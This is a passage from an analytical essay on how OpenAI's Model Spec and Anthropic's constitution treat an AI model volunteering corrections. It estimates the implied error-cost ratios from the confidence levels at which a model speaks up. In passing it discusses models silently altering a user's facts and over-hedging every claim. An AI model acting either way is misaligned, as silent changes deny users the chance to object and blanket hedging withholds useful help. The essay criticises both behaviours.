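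The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer this request from what it thinks they want to hear. So a model that guesses a user would prefer to keep believing the Los Angeles election rumour shouldn't treat that guess as permission to leave the rumour uncorrected.

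The new text also comes closer to addressing unrequested corrections. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and says the model can raise these "when appropriate". The model shouldn't treat a prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse".

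This seems to favour telling users about an error over silently fixing it. An assistant that changes 2008 to 2012 without comment is predicting that the user would agree. That prediction is usually right, but if the assistant has the date wrong, the user gets no chance to object. The text doesn't cover how likely an error must be before raising it is "appropriate".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. That gives outsiders a small part in setting the error costs, but they can't object to a ratio the company hasn't stated. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

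Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets a similar default. Claude should share relevant information without being asked, unless other considerations outweigh this, such as the information not being useful enough. In one of its examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug and Claude notices others. Claude should point them out, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but not necessarily fix them. The correction is unprompted, but the user still decides what to do about the other bugs.

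Anthropic also doesn't treat silence as automatically safe. It says that being unhelpful is never "trivially safe" and that it doesn't want "hedge-everything" help. On this view, M is not zero, and an assistant shouldn't try to avoid blame by flagging doubt about every claim.

When informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and usually keep its opinions to itself. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it. This fits the argument that a topic being contested doesn't by itself justify a higher threshold. Cases in between are harder. In 2005, for example, official advice on infant feeding sounded much clearer than the evidence was.

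On the other side, Anthropic points out that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It doesn't say how much extra confidence this should require, if any.

Anthropic leaves this open partly on purpose, because it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. But it says rules make most sense when errors are severe or there is reason to think individual judgement isn't robust enough. Both conditions can hold for corrections. A wrong remark about epilepsy tablets could be very harmful, and small models often make decisions that contradict their own stated probabilities. For medicines at least, there is a decent case for a rule requiring the assistant to search before it objects.

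Developers could say much more than "when appropriate" by choosing better examples, even though no single published number would suit both the cold-and-flu drink and the epilepsy tablets. If we ignore the fixed cost, an assistant that speaks up at probability q shows that W / M is below q / (1 − q). Most examples involve an error the assistant is practically sure of, like the extra bugs. If it speaks up when it is 99% sure, we learn only that a wrongful correction is less than 99 times as bad as a missed one.

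Two less obvious examples would narrow the range of the ratio. Suppose a developer wrote that the assistant should correct an ordinary date when it is 70% sure and stay silent when it is 60% sure. A wrongful correction would then have to be between 1.5 and 2.3 times as bad as a missed one. Users who found that policy too timid or too pushy could dispute those specific numbers.
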